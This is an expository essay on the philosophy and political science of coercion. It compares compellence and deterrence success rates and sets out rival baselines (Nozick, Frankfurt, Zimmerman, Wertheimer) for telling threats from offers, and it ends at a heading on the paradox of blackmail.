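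Sechser settles disputes about the status quo by looking at what has physically changed. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a small island in the Aegean and telling the other side to drop its claim. Sechser excludes these episodes because each side could have complied by doing nothing. He treats a threat made to protect something just seized as deterrent, and says this implies no judgement about who ought to own it. The rule makes his coding consistent, but it does not record what the target regards as its own, which a test of loss aversion would need.

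For each episode, Sechser recorded whether the target complied fully, partly or not at all. He counted a threat as a success only if the target complied fully, which meant voluntarily meeting the main substance of the demand. By that standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41.4%) succeeded. The American threat to Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait, even though the United States and its allies then drove it out. Iran's release of its American hostages in 1981 doesn't count as a success because the threat of force had faded by then.

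Other estimates are lower. Biddle cites Downes's review of five studies, which put the success rate of compellence at about 35%. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found a 30% success rate for nuclear compellence.

### Why deterrence has no comparable rate

Sechser compares his 41.4% success rate for compellence with two estimates for extended deterrence, in which a state threatens force to protect another country. Huth estimated that extended deterrence succeeds about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic estimated 50% among great powers. Both figures are higher than Sechser's, which fits the usual view that compelling is harder than deterring, but he calls the comparison tentative.

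Part of the difficulty is that successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Suppose a country has a standing threat against 100 potential attackers. Ninety do nothing. Ten prepare to attack, and five of those back down after a warning. A researcher who counts only the visible crises will report a success rate of 50%. The true rate is 95% if the threat also restrained the other 90, but 50% if none of them ever wanted to attack.

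Counting visible crises can also overstate how often deterrence works. Lebow and Stein charged that Huth and Russett had counted successes where the supposed attacker had made no clear challenge. Even the deterrer may not know whether an attack was coming. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, cites Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, which was meant to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was coming, as a damaging misjudgement of American intentions. If the missiles had stayed and no invasion had followed, Khrushchev could have claimed to have deterred an attack that nobody was about to make.

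This problem affects compellence less, because a state is unlikely to demand something the target already meant to give up. Sechser knew of no such case in his data.

An older study by Walter Petersen compared the two kinds of threat directly and found that deterrent threats succeeded more often. Sechser thinks its method exaggerated how often compellence fails. Petersen counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat, including the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, which came without a prior demand. He also counted attempts to change the status quo without a demand, such as the secret construction of the Cuban missile sites.

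### How states choose their threats

Even a complete record of threats would not show how hard compellence is, because coercers decide how much to ask for. In the bargaining example, suppose there will be only one dispute and the coercer thinks there is a 45% chance that the target is tough. If it asks for 60, it is sure to get it. If it asks for 80, it has a 55% chance of success and a 45% chance of a war worth 30, for an average of 57.5. It therefore does better to ask for 60, a demand that always succeeds.

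Now suppose that better weapons cut the coercer's losses in a war from 20 to 10. A war is now worth 40 to it, and asking for 80 brings an average of 62. It therefore asks for 80 and fails 45% of the time. Either type of target would still accept the same demands as before, so compelling it is no harder. The success rate has fallen because the coercer has less to lose from war and is more willing to risk refusal.

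Sechser's data fit this account. States with higher military spending than their targets won full compliance in 36.2% of cases, compared with 59.6% for other challengers. Nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear ones succeeded in only six of 33 cases. Weapons are unlikely to make threats less frightening. One plausible explanation is that stronger states make more ambitious demands, although these simple comparisons do not control for other differences between the cases.

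Half of the threats accompanied by a mobilisation or other show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest, but the same caution applies to this finding. Visible preparations may make a threat more credible, as Schelling's account implies, but states may also mobilise mainly when they care enough to follow through.

Selection also affects deterrence, because potential attackers choose which commitments to test. James Fearon showed that, once a crisis has begun, an alliance between the defender and the threatened country may be associated with the failure of deterrence. Potential attackers know about the alliance in advance and the hesitant ones are discouraged, so those who start a crisis anyway are likely to be unusually determined. The alliance may therefore have prevented many attacks even if deterrence often fails in the crises that do occur.

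### How far the claim holds

Sechser finds it curious that so many scholars accept the asymmetry when so little empirical research supports it. The doubters have a strong case against using success rates to prove it. His figure differs from the two for deterrence by about 9 to 18 percentage points, and differences in which threats states make, or which ones researchers count, could account for that.

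The psychological argument is more persuasive, but it supports a narrower claim. People tend to resist giving up what they regard as their own, and compellent demands often require that. Bob has always had the $1,000 Alice demands, would get nothing in return, and has no assurance that she won't demand more, so he should be harder to compel than a stranger would be to deter from taking Alice's own money. But when two states both regard a valley as theirs, loss aversion gives no reason to expect that deterring the one outside from entering is easier than compelling the one inside to leave.

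## Threats, offers and the expected course of events

Deterrence and compellence differ in what the threatener wants the target to do. Threats and offers differ in what the proposer will do to the target, or for him, depending on his answer. The two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations:

| What the target must do | Penalty for refusing | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
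| Refrain | "Do not testify or I hurt you" | "Stay out of the auction and I will pay you $500" |
| Act | "Return what you stole or I sue" | "Return my lost dog and I will pay you $500" |

A person who threatens a witness is deterring him, since the witness only has to stay silent, yet most people would call the demand extortionate. Few people would object when the owner of stolen goods threatens to sue the thief, although this is compellence, since the thief has to hand something over. The working definition of extortion explains the difference by what each person gains from carrying out the threat. The first gains nothing by hurting a witness who has already testified, except perhaps the fear of other witnesses, whereas the owner can recover the goods through a lawsuit even if the thief would never return them willingly. Extortion and compellence are therefore different categories, although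 Alice's demand for $1,000 belongs to both.

It is often harder to tell a penalty from a reward than to tell acting from refraining, because only the baseline separates a penalty from a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of a robber and a drug company, both of whom could tell a man "your money or your life". The robber is threatening to kill him, while the company may be offering to save him.

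### Three values for the target

In 1975 the political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a comparison of three values. Let *a* be the value to the target of complying, *b* the value of refusing, and *n* the value of what would have happened if the proposer had made no proposal. The last is close to what AI researchers call the default point. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, gives Steiner's conditions as follows:

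- an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*;
- a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*;
- a throffer, which joins a threat for refusing to a reward for complying, if *a* > *n* > *b*.

By these conditions, the bookseller is still making Bob an offer and Alice is still threatening him. Suppose Alice instead demands Bob's bicycle, which is worth $200 to him. She promises him $300 for it and says she will press the button if he keeps it. Bob is then $100 better off if he complies and $10,000 worse off if he refuses, so her proposal is a throffer.

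Stevens objects that these conditions work only for proposals worth accepting. If someone offers a woman a handful of beans for her cow, she will probably prefer to keep the cow. Refusing is better for her than complying, so *a* is not greater than *b*, and Steiner's conditions do not count the proposal as an offer, even though it is a bad offer. Weak threats raise the same problem. A man who demands money and threatens only a scolding has made a threat, even if his target would much rather be scolded than pay.

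Stevens's third example combines the beans with a threat of death. The woman would give up her cow to save her life, but she would rather the man had never approached her. Her order of preference is therefore *n* > *a* > *b*, which makes the proposal a plain threat on Steiner's account, even though she would also get the beans.

Stevens objects that *n* is a single value, which measures how well the target would have done without the proposal but not what each of her two actions would have been worth. He replaces it with *c*, the value of doing what the proposer wants, and *d*, the value of not doing it, both as they would have been without the proposal. An offer makes one action more attractive, a threat makes one less attractive, and each leaves the other action unchanged. A throffer makes one action more attractive and the other less attractive.

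Suppose the cow is worth $100 and the beans $1. Without the proposal, "complying" would mean giving the cow away for nothing:

| Proposal | Complying, with the proposal (*a*) | Complying, without it (*c*) | Refusing, with the proposal (*b*) | Refusing, without it (*d*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans for the cow | $1 | $0 | $100 | $100 | Offer |
| Beans for the cow, or death | $1 | $0 | Death | $100 | Throffer |
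| $1,000, or Alice presses the button | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $10,000 | Threat |

Stevens's conditions apply equally to acting and refraining, so they give the same results whether the proposer wants something done or left undone.

A threat is easy to turn into a throffer. If Alice promises to send Bob one dollar back, complying is worth $9,001 to him with her proposal and $9,000 without it, which is enough to make her threat a throffer, though on Steiner's account she would have to return more than the $1,000 she takes. Stevens treats throffers as a third category, neither threats nor offers, so an agent that refused only threats in his sense could be exploited by anyone willing to add a dollar.

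The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler test that avoids this problem. A proposal is a threat if the promised consequence the target likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline. A robber who will hurt a passer-by for keeping her valuables is making a threat, because she would normally keep them and come to no harm. A travel agent who insists on payment for a holiday is making an offer, since a customer who doesn't pay normally doesn't get one. Throffers count as threats on this test, because refusing one leaves the target worse off than normal. This suits an agent that wants to resist extortion, since a reward for complying doesn't reduce the threatened harm.

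### Nozick's conditions

Most later work on the subject starts from "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the encyclopedia's simplified version, one person coerces another if he wants to keep her from doing something, he credibly tells her that he will attach a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it, and she refrains partly to avoid that consequence. If she defies the threat, he has only attempted coercion.

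Nozick describes all coercion as preventing someone from acting. Robbery fits this description only if we say that the robber prevents his victim from keeping her wallet. Such rewording can make compellence look like deterrence, but this is not a problem here, because Nozick's account does not depend on who has to move first.

*Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick, traces his conditions to earlier ones by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and goes through the cases that led him to change them. Suppose a man hears "one more step, and you are dead" and stops because he thinks the speaker is warning him about a loose rock, when the speaker is in fact threatening to shoot him. The man has done what the speaker wanted, but Nozick does not count him as coerced because he did not know about the threat. In another case, a listener tells a speaker, "If you say another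 word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The speaker may stop talking, but if he went on, he would only go unheard. Nozick therefore adds that defying the threat must leave the target worse off.

Nozick also separates threats from warnings by the proposer's reasons. Suppose an employer announces that he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. If he would prefer to stay open and has committed himself to closing only to influence the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close after such a vote anyway and wants them to know, he is warning them. The handout treats as disputed the case of an employer who would close anyway but makes the announcement because he hopes it will change the vote. This would be a warning on Nozick's account, because Nozick considers why the employer has decided to close, not just why he speaks.

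Even with these conditions, we still need a baseline for judging whether the promised consequence is worse. Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposer threatens someone if he would make the consequences of her action worse than they would have been in that course of events, and makes an offer if he would make them better. But "normal" and "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and Nozick gave two cases in which these differ.

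### The slave and the drug supplier

In the first case, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. Suppose the beating would reduce the slave's well-being by 10 units and the task would reduce it by 3.

If the baseline is what usually happens, the slave expects to lose 10. Refusing leaves him at that baseline, and complying leaves him 7 above it because he loses only 3, so the owner has made an offer. If the baseline is what the owner ought to do, the slave loses nothing, because the owner ought not to beat him. Refusing then leaves him 10 below the baseline and complying leaves him 3 below it, so the owner has made a threat. Nozick thought that the proposal was an offer by the first baseline but that the second explained why the slave seems coerced.

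The second case involves a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20. In the version given by Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, the supplier announces one day that the addict must also perform a disagreeable task. Suppose the dose is worth $100 to the addict and he would pay $30 to avoid the task:

- in the usual course of events, he buys the dose and is $80 better off than without it;
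- if he complies with the new demand, he is $50 better off;
- if he refuses, he gets no dose and gains nothing.

Compared with the predicted course of events, the addict is $80 worse off if he refuses, so the supplier has made a threat. But if the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, the addict gets no dose in the morally required course of events, which is also what happens if he refuses. Complying leaves him $50 better off than that, so by the moral baseline the supplier has made an offer. The results are reversed for the slave, whose owner makes an offer by the predicted baseline and a threat by the moral one.

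In Nozick's slightly different wording, which Stevens quotes, the supplier waives the $20 and asks the addict to beat somebody up instead. Complying is now worth $70 to the addict. Without the proposal, beating the man up and buying the dose as usual would have been worth $50. The proposal therefore makes the beating worth $20 more and refusing worth $80 less, which makes it a throffer on Stevens's account. According to the *Coercion* handout on Nozick, he also found both a threat and an offer in this proposal. If another dealer will sell the addict a dose for $20, refusing leaves him no worse off, and Stevens classes the proposal as an offer.

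Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer also depends on the relationship between the two men. Suppose the police arrest the regular supplier, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest asks the addict to beat up the same person in return for the same drug. Nozick regards this as an offer because the addict had no reason to expect anything from the stranger, even though refusing still leaves the addict without the drug.

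### Choosing between the two baselines

When the expected and morally required courses of events diverge, Nozick uses the one the target prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the morally required course, in which his owner doesn't beat him. The addict prefers the expected course, in which he buys his dose for $20. By this rule, both the owner and the supplier are making threats.

A target will usually prefer whichever course is better for him. In practice, a proposal therefore counts as a threat under Nozick's rule if refusing leaves the target worse off than he would be under at least one of the two baselines. It can be an offer only if refusing leaves him no worse off than he would be under either. The rule is quite demanding for a proposer, who has to meet the target's ordinary expectations as well as his moral claims.

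The philosopher Michael Gorr objected that if the target's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, they should also matter when the baselines coincide. He favoured letting those preferences decide in every case. The encyclopedia replies that people can prefer almost anything. A worker might like to be paid for doing nothing, and a customer might like free electricity. If their preferences set the baseline, an employer coerces the worker by threatening to dismiss him for shirking, and a power company coerces the customer by threatening to cut him off for not paying. Nozick avoids this by giving the target a choice of only two baselines. He still has to explain why preferences should matter at all, and the encyclopedia's reply doesn't answer that part of Gorr's objection.

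Stevens objects instead that the classification should not depend on what the proposer ought to do. His example is a blackmailer who may threaten to tell the press about an affair or the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. She ought to keep quiet about the affair and ought to report the crime, yet people regard both proposals as threats. This is a good objection to using the moral baseline alone, but less of a problem for Nozick's rule. If the blackmailer would otherwise have said nothing to the police, the victim prefers her silence to a report, so the predicted baseline applies and the proposal is a threat.

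### Making the harm expected

A purely predicted baseline has a more serious weakness, because the proposer may be able to change what the target expects. Stevens compares two highwaymen. The first points a gun at a traveller and says "your money or your life", which is a threat. The second points a gun at her and says he is going to kill her, then later, with the gun still at her head, says "your money or your life". By then she expects to die, so his demand improves on the expected course of events by giving her a way to survive, and it counts as an offer under this baseline.

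Stevens accepts this result and concludes that offers can be coercive. He imagines the second highwayman pleading that he only increased the traveller's options from one to two, and finds that this does not excuse him. Both men want money and use the same means to get it, so Stevens sees no moral difference between the threat and the offer.

Alice could use the same method by starting her timer at nine o'clock without asking for anything, then proposing at ten to stop it for $1,000. By ten, Bob already expects to lose his money at noon, so her demand counts as an offer to save it. An agent that refused only threats, and judged proposals by what it expected when they were made, would pay her. Stevens's conclusion that some offers are coercive would not help such an agent unless it could also recognise those offers.

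One remedy is to predict the course of events from before Alice's first move. Bob then has $10,000 at the baseline, and refusing leaves him far below it. But an earlier date can give odd results in other cases. Before the addict met his supplier, he had no one to sell him drugs for $20, so from that date the supplier's new demand counts as an offer. Nozick's rule handles Alice's case without an earlier date, because Bob prefers the course of events in which she behaves as she ought to.

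Defining the baseline as the expected course of events can cause problems even when nobody has planned the harm. The *Coercion* handout on Nozick considers a rescuer who demands something from a drowning man. If people normally save those who are drowning, the rescuer is threatening to withhold the usual help, but if people normally let them drown, he is making an offer. So if the baseline depends only on what is expected, the worse a society treats drowning people, the more its rescuers can demand without making a threat.

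### The merchant's higher price

In 1973 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised the opposite objection to Nozick's baseline, that it can count an innocent change as a threat. *Coercion* (2026), the next handout in the same course, describes his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

Suppose a loaf of bread is worth $5 to a customer, the usual price is $2, and the merchant now wants $3. In the expected course of events, she pays $2 and gains $3. If she buys at the new price she gains $2, and if she refuses she gains nothing. The addict's outcomes rank in the same order. If the supplier is threatening the addict by adding a task to the usual price, the merchant seems to be threatening the customer by adding a dollar. Nozick's preference rule doesn't avoid this result, because even if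 the merchant has every right to charge $3, the customer prefers the expected course in which he charges $2.

The objection applies only to a merchant with no close competitor. Zimmerman points out that if the customer can get a better price elsewhere, the merchant's proposal is merely unattractive. If another shop sells the same loaf for $2, she can refuse and still get the $3 gain she expected. Stevens concedes that his own conditions make any monopolist's price increase a throffer, even though he agrees with Frankfurt that it is an offer.

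A defender of Nozick could add that people expect prices to rise from time to time. If the merchant had announced the increase a month ago, his customer would now expect to pay $3, and today's price would not be a threat. But this reply only helps with increases that customers expect. It would be strange if a surprise increase of a dollar were a threat and the same increase with a month's notice were not.

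### Subtracting the proposer

Frankfurt instead asks what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. The proposer is making a threat if his intervention would leave the target worse off than that, and an offer if it would leave her better off. On this "subtraction" baseline, the merchant's past prices are irrelevant. Without him the customer would have no loaf, and she would also have none if she refused to buy, so he has made her an offer at either price.

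The subtraction baseline also correctly classifies both highwaymen as making threats, because without them the traveller keeps her money and her life. The second highwayman gains nothing by first announcing that he will kill her, because subtracting him also removes the announcement. Alice's early timer doesn't help her either, because without Alice there is no timer and Bob has $10,000.

The slave owner's proposal is a threat too. His intervention is the beating, and without it the slave would lose nothing, so refusing leaves the slave 10 worse off. This gives Nozick's result without any claim about what the owner ought to do, but it depends on how much of the owner's involvement we remove. If we remove only today's proposal, the usual beating goes ahead and the owner has made an offer. He has made a threat only if we remove the beatings as well.

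Unlike Nozick's account, simple subtraction classes the drug supplier's proposal as an offer, because the addict who refuses it gets no dose, just as he would without the supplier. Stevens thinks this is correct because the supplier has only replaced his old terms with less favourable ones. The *Coercion* handout on Nozick makes the same point by comparing the supplier with a baker who raises the price of bread after keeping it the same for a year. On this view, the addict had no more claim to the old price than the baker's customers had.

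The results are harder to accept for other benefits. In one of Stevens's examples, a parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. Without the parent's intervention there would be no pocket money, so subtraction makes this an offer of pocket money for good behaviour, although most parents would admit that it is a threat. In another, a magistrate promises not to fine an offender if she pleads guilty. Without the magistrate's intervention there would be no fine, so subtraction makes this a threat, but Stevens regards it as an offer.

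The magistrate's proposal has the same structure as the slave owner's. Each will inflict a harm unless the target does as he asks, and in each case subtracting the proposer removes the harm. To say that the owner is making a threat and the magistrate an offer, we need some further difference between them. The obvious one is that the magistrate may properly impose the fine and the owner may not properly beat the slave, but simple subtraction does not account for it.

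Stevens objects to the idea of intervention because a person can intervene only by doing something, but many threats are threats to stop doing something. He prefers to talk about what the proposer will be responsible for, since someone who fails to water a plant may be responsible for its death.

### When withholding a benefit is a threat

Frankfurt recognised that a proposer can sometimes threaten a person by refusing to help her. He held that this happens when the proposer has her "in his power", which requires three things:

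- *dependency*: she cannot readily get the benefit from anyone else;
- *need*: without it, her welfare would deteriorate significantly or she would remain in a condition she finds undesirable;
- *exploitation*: he demands an unfair or improper price for it.

Under Frankfurt's conditions, the supplier's proposal is a threat if the addict needs the drug and has no other source, because a beating is an improper thing to demand in exchange. A merchant who raises the price of bread is still making an offer as long as the new price is fair. But the stranger who approaches the addict after the arrest is also making a threat, since the addict depends on him just as much and he demands the same beating. Frankfurt's conditions are based on the target's present position, so they remove the difference that Nozick saw between the stranger and the regular supplier.

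The following table gives the results for a target who needs the benefit and has no other source of it. It assumes that the merchant's new price is fair:

| Proposal | Expected course alone | Nozick's preference rule | Simple subtraction | Subtraction with Frankfurt's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First highwayman demands money | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Second highwayman announces a killing, then demands money | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat |
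| Owner will skip a beating in return for a task | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Regular supplier adds a task to the price | Threat | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Stranger demands the same task | Offer | Offer | Offer | Threat |
| Merchant raises the price | Threat | Threat | Offer | Offer |

Frankfurt's conditions give the most intuitive results for several of these cases, but two of the three face clear counterexamples. Stevens accepts the first condition, because a person who can easily get the same benefit elsewhere has no reason to care whether this proposer withholds it. He rejects the need condition with the example of a man who owes a woman a million dollars and says he will pay only if she does something for him. If she is rich enough to do without the money, the threat is weaker, but it is still a threat. Zimmerman adds, quoting the philosopher Daniel Lyons, that "need" is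 too elastic to draw a precise line, since a greedy person can feel that he needs a great deal.

Stevens challenges the exploitation condition with the case of an employee who is embezzling money from her firm and could not easily find another job. Her employer says he will dismiss her unless she stops. His demand is perfectly fair, yet he is threatening her. Zimmerman borrows a similar case from Lyons, in which a donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give, and his demand may be just, but he is still making a threat. Both men threaten to end something that the target has come to expect, so Nozick's predicted baseline correctly counts these cases as threats, while Frankfurt's conditions do not.

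Frankfurt's conditions may also conflate exploitation with coercion. Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, objects that someone can exploit a hard choice he did nothing to create, which may have come about by chance. Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island where all the jobs are bad. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and offers him a job as an alternative to starving. The second takes no part in the kidnapping but finds the man first and makes him the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only the first coerces him.

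This is the basis of Zimmerman's own solution, which keeps the expected course of events as the baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. The offer is coercive because the owner is actively preventing the slave from being free, a feasible situation that the slave would strongly prefer. By the same reasoning, a monopolist who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges a sick man an outrageous price coerces him. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock instead, charging the same price would only exploit him. Alice's early timer would make her ten o'clock proposal a coercive offer, because she herself put Bob's money in danger.

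Zimmerman wanted an account of coercive offers that did not depend on anyone's rights or duties. An editor at the journal that published his paper tested it with two cases. In the first, a man steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if she performs a disagreeable task. In the second, she had stolen the car from him years earlier, and he takes it back and makes her the same offer. In both cases he has taken her out of a situation she strongly prefers, so both offers should be coercive on Zimmerman's account. Zimmerman was sure about the first but not the second, where the man was taking back his own car.

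## Moral baselines and accounts without a baseline

The two stolen-car cases differ in who has a right to the car. The thief ought to return it unconditionally, so if the woman refuses his task, she ends up worse off than he is entitled to leave her. The man who took back his own car owes her nothing, so she still has all she has a right to expect from him if she refuses. Many philosophers therefore include rights in the definition of a threat. On their view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than the proposer's duties allow. The moral baseline is what the proposer owes the target.

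### Wertheimer's test

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who developed it in a 1987 book from how American courts treat contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Coercion*, Wertheimer's test for a coercive threat has two parts. The proposer must indicate that, if the target refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

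The second part of the test excludes trivial threats, and whether it is met depends on the demand as well as the harm. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but few people would accept it as a reason to commit murder. Zimmerman gives an example near the lower limit: "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer." This is a threat because nobody has a right to ruin the blazer, but the owner saves only a dollar by paying, and Zimmerman is unsure whether she would be coerced if she paid. This part of the test is not needed to tell threats from offers.

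### The price of a rescue

Suppose a swimmer is drowning in a lake. A passer-by, the only other person there, could throw him a rope at no risk to himself, and says he will do so for $1,000. The swimmer would much rather lose $1,000 than drown, so he has no reasonable choice but to pay, whatever the passer-by's duties are. Whether he has received a threat depends entirely on those duties:

| What the passer-by owes the swimmer | The swimmer's position if he gets what he is owed | His position if he refuses to pay $1,000 | Result |
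|---|---|---|---|
| A free rescue | Alive | Drowned | Threat |
| A rescue for the $50 that the rope cost | Alive and $50 poorer | Drowned | Threat |
| Nothing | Drowned | Drowned | Offer |

If the passer-by has a duty to rescue the swimmer for the cost of the rope, he can ask for $50 without making a threat, but not $1,000.

If the only way to save the swimmer were to dive into a dangerous current, most people would say he had no duty to do it. His demand would then be an offer, even though his words and the swimmer's two options would be the same. As the rescue gets harder, from using a rope to diving into the current, the threat at some point becomes an offer, and two people who agree about every fact of the case may disagree about where. If the duties are legal ones, the same demand can be a threat in a country that requires easy rescues and an offer in a neighbouring country that does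 not.

One clear advantage of the moral baseline over the predicted one is that it doesn't let rescuers demand more just because people normally let strangers drown. If the passer-by owes the swimmer a rescue, he still owes it no matter how many other people have neglected the same duty.

### Why coercion may need moral terms

Michael Garnett's 2018 article *Coercion* adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer to explain why many philosophers think a definition of coercion needs moral terms. A private pharmacist offers a customer urgently needed medicine for $50, a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense the same medicine free, demands $50 for himself before handing it over. Both customers must pay $50 or go without, but only the second seems to have a good claim to get his money back on the grounds that he was coerced. The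 difference appears to be that he already had a right to the medicine.

The predicted baseline also separates these cases, but only while people expect to pay nothing at a public pharmacy. If the corrupt pharmacist has demanded $50 from everyone for years, people who don't pay him normally get no medicine, so the predicted baseline makes his demand an offer. Yet his customers still seem entitled to a refund. The two pharmacists will always differ factually as well as morally, for example because of the public pharmacy's rules, but Garnett thinks the factual difference matters only because it affects the customer's rights.

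Defining coercion in moral terms also suits how people use the idea. When we find that someone was coerced, we usually conclude that the coercer acted wrongly, that the victim is not fully to blame for what he did, or that he need not keep a promise he made. To support such conclusions, a definition has to exclude threats that people are entitled to make. In Garnett's example, a man will keep a visitor out of his walled garden unless she signs a contract. Restricting someone's movement normally needs a justification, but he has one, and her signature is still valid. The philosopher Cheyney Ryan, whom Anderson (2010) discusses in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, considers a woman who stops a rapist by threatening to kill him. Ryan thinks it would be absurd to say that she has coerced him.

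But a definition based on rights also excludes cases that many people do regard as coercive. Garnett lists three:

- a woman tells a man who is desperately in love with her that she will leave him unless he breaks with his religious community;
- a buyer with no responsibility for a poor man's situation offers him $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price, and he sees no other way to get money;
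- a government deters a man from drinking and driving by threatening a fair penalty.

Nobody in these cases threatens to violate anyone's rights. The woman may end the relationship, the buyer may keep his money, and the state may punish drunk drivers. The legal philosopher William Edmundson accepts that just laws are therefore not coercive. If the state is justified in punishing wrongdoers, its threat to punish them does not make them worse off than they ought to be. His conclusion contradicts a long tradition that treats coercion as the state's characteristic tool. Wertheimer and others instead allow that some coercion is justified.

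Defenders of moral definitions reply that these three cases may involve coercion in some sense, but not the sense that makes a contract void or an action wrong. Garnett accepts their account of that sense but thinks another sense also matters morally. He distinguishes coercion as a wrong, which requires a threat to someone's rights, from coercion as something bad in a person's life, which is being subject to another person's will. A person can be subject to another's will without having been wronged. This is a sensible way to settle the dispute about the word, but it means that "was he coerced?" can have two correct answers, depending on which sense is meant.

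### The circularity objection

A common objection to moral definitions is that they get the order of explanation backwards. Zimmerman and Anderson both argue along these lines, and the reasoning can take the following form:

1. Coercing someone is wrong unless there is a special justification for it, and it is wrong because it is coercion.
2. If one fact explains another, we must be able to establish the first without already assuming the second.
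3. On a moral definition, we can establish that a proposal is coercive only by first establishing that it threatens to wrong the target.
4. The coerciveness of a proposal therefore cannot explain why the proposal is wrong, which contradicts the first premise.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, an earlier paper by Anderson, supports the first premise with a comparison. A robber points a gun at a woman to get her wallet, and a policeman points a gun at the robber to stop him. They use much the same technique, but only the robber acts wrongly. If a private group used this technique to enforce its own good causes, the state could rightfully stop it. The natural explanation is that private groups may not coerce people, even for good ends. That explanation requires us to recognise coercion before deciding whether it was wrong.

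The moralist can reply that the argument confuses two wrongs. The definition assumes that letting the swimmer drown would be wrong, while the wrong we want to explain is charging him $1,000 for a rescue. We can establish the first without mentioning coercion, because a passer-by who owed him a rescue and silently walked on would also act wrongly. The second then follows, because the rescuer is selling something he ought to give away. Similarly, the definition of theft assumes that the goods belong to somebody else, but we can still say that an act was wrong because it was theft. The moralist can add that the private group wrongs people because it has no authority over them.

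Zimmerman anticipates this reply. He accepts that a moralist can explain the wrong as a failure to give unconditionally what one owes unconditionally, but he thinks this is the wrong kind of explanation because it refers to a broken duty and leaves out what coercion does to the victim's freedom. In his view, coercion is wrong because it frustrates the victim's desire not to face the choice, or because it uses the victim's preferences as a mere means to somebody else's ends. Nozick's preference rule has a further problem. It sometimes uses a moral baseline and sometimes a predicted one, so it needs two separate explanations of why coercion is wrong.

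A dispute about wages prompted Zimmerman's paper. Nozick held that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone else has acted within their rights. Socialists and their opponents had long argued about whether such workers were free. If Nozick is right, the two sides must first settle whether capitalism is just. Zimmerman says that by then nobody would care whether it was also coercive.

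The moralist's reply succeeds against the charge of strict circularity, but Zimmerman is right that a moral definition can't help people who disagree about rights. If two governments both claim a valley, each can say that it is only demanding what the other owes it, and under the definition each demand is a threat or an offer depending on whose claim we accept.

### Zimmerman's alternative

Zimmerman's own account does not appeal to rights. It keeps the predicted baseline, but an offer is coercive if the proposer is actively preventing the target from being in another feasible situation that the target would strongly prefer. A proposer could always object that a better starting point would be too great a burden on him. Zimmerman considers that burden in judging feasibility only when the proposer has merely failed to help. A slave owner might lose a fortune by freeing his slaves, but he is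 the one keeping them enslaved, so their freedom is still a feasible alternative.

On this account, it makes no difference what the passer-by at the lake owes the swimmer. If passers-by do not usually help, he is making an offer, and the offer is not coercive because he did nothing to put the swimmer in danger. It would be coercive if he had pushed the swimmer in. Zimmerman adds a less obvious case. A man knows that a non-swimmer is going boating and removes the life jacket from the boat. The boat later capsizes by accident, and the man offers a rescue in exchange for the victim's life savings. Zimmerman considers this offer coercive too, because the victim would have been safe if the man had left the life jacket alone.

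A stranger who charges a fortune to rescue someone still acts wrongly. Zimmerman thinks that if the person in danger promises the stranger their life savings, the promise is probably as void as one made to the man who pushed them in. In his view, the promise to the stranger is void because of exploitation rather than coercion. He leaves open whether failing to help can be as bad as causing harm.

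Zimmerman's own example of two prosecutors shows that preventing someone from being in a situation he prefers is not enough to make an offer coercive. One prosecutor has a strong case against a man for trafficking heroin, charges him, and only later thinks of offering a lighter charge in return for evidence. The other has a weak case and brings the trafficking charge to frighten the man into pleading guilty to something less. Both have deprived the man of a situation he strongly prefers, facing no charge, but Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer. He concludes that, at least in some cases, the proposer must also have intended to make the target vulnerable to the offer.

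The intention condition does not fully solve the problem of the stolen cars. The man who took back his own car presumably did so because it was his, not to make the woman need it. But a thief who steals a car on impulse and thinks of the disagreeable task a week later also lacks the required intention, and his offer is just as objectionable as if he had planned it. Zimmerman's answer to the recovered car is that if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up a few intuitions. That is a fair reply to one awkward case, but it is less persuasive when rights so easily explain the difference between recovering a car and stealing one.

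The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Coercion* suggests that the argument over coercive offers may be largely about words. If a man keeps someone on an island and then offers them a bad job, we could say that keeping them there is the coercion and that the offer merely exploits it.

### The paradox of blackmail

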